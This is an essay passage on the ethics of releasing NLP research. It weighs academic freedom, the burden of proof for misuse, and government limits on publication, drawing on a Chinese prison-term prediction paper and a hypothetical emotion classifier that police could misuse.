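Debates about restricting research often turn to a 2019 paper by Chen and others that used Chinese court records to predict prison terms. Leins and colleagues asked whether a conference should have published it and who had the right to decide. The paper's intended use, helping judges, troubled them more than its possible misuse. They doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, should be an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to be one. But they suggested that it could require each release of code or a model to include a structured risk assessment and a plan for managing any risks.

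Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, reply that Leins and colleagues neglect academic freedom. They would presume that research may go ahead unless critics show that harm is a real probability, and they think the critics of the prison-term paper have not shown this. They also warn against imposing European or North American standards on researchers elsewhere.

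Release decisions depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. If researchers had to show that nobody could misuse their work, they could publish almost nothing, as the checklist's easy "yes" answers suggest. If critics have to show that misuse is probable, they need evidence, which police forces keep secret. For the invented classifier, critics could show this if the police were known to be developing similar software, as Chinese laboratories are known to be doing for Uyghur and Tibetan. The prison-term case was less clear, and Tsarapatsanis and Aletras admit that they are not experts on Chinese legal affairs.

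Governments could instead restrict research or its publication. Leins and colleagues recall that the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence, which it later granted, before publishing his work on bird flu. According to Kaffee and colleagues, Marchant and Pope argued in 2009 against forbidding research by law because no country can enforce a ban abroad, laws are imprecise and soon out of date, politicians may use them for narrow interests, and nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will prove harmful. Marchant and Pope would rather regulate misuse and leave limits on publication to scientists.

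These arguments are strong against a general ban on emotion recognition but weaker against one team's decision to keep its labelled posts private, which needs no law or international agreement. Harm is also easier to predict when the police already monitor the people concerned, and a law against misuse offers little protection when the state is the likely abuser.

Speakers of the language have the most at stake, so the team could ask them before deciding. They may well disagree with each other. For example, a crisis-line volunteer may want to use the classifier immediately, while an activist whose friends are in prison may want the team to delete it.
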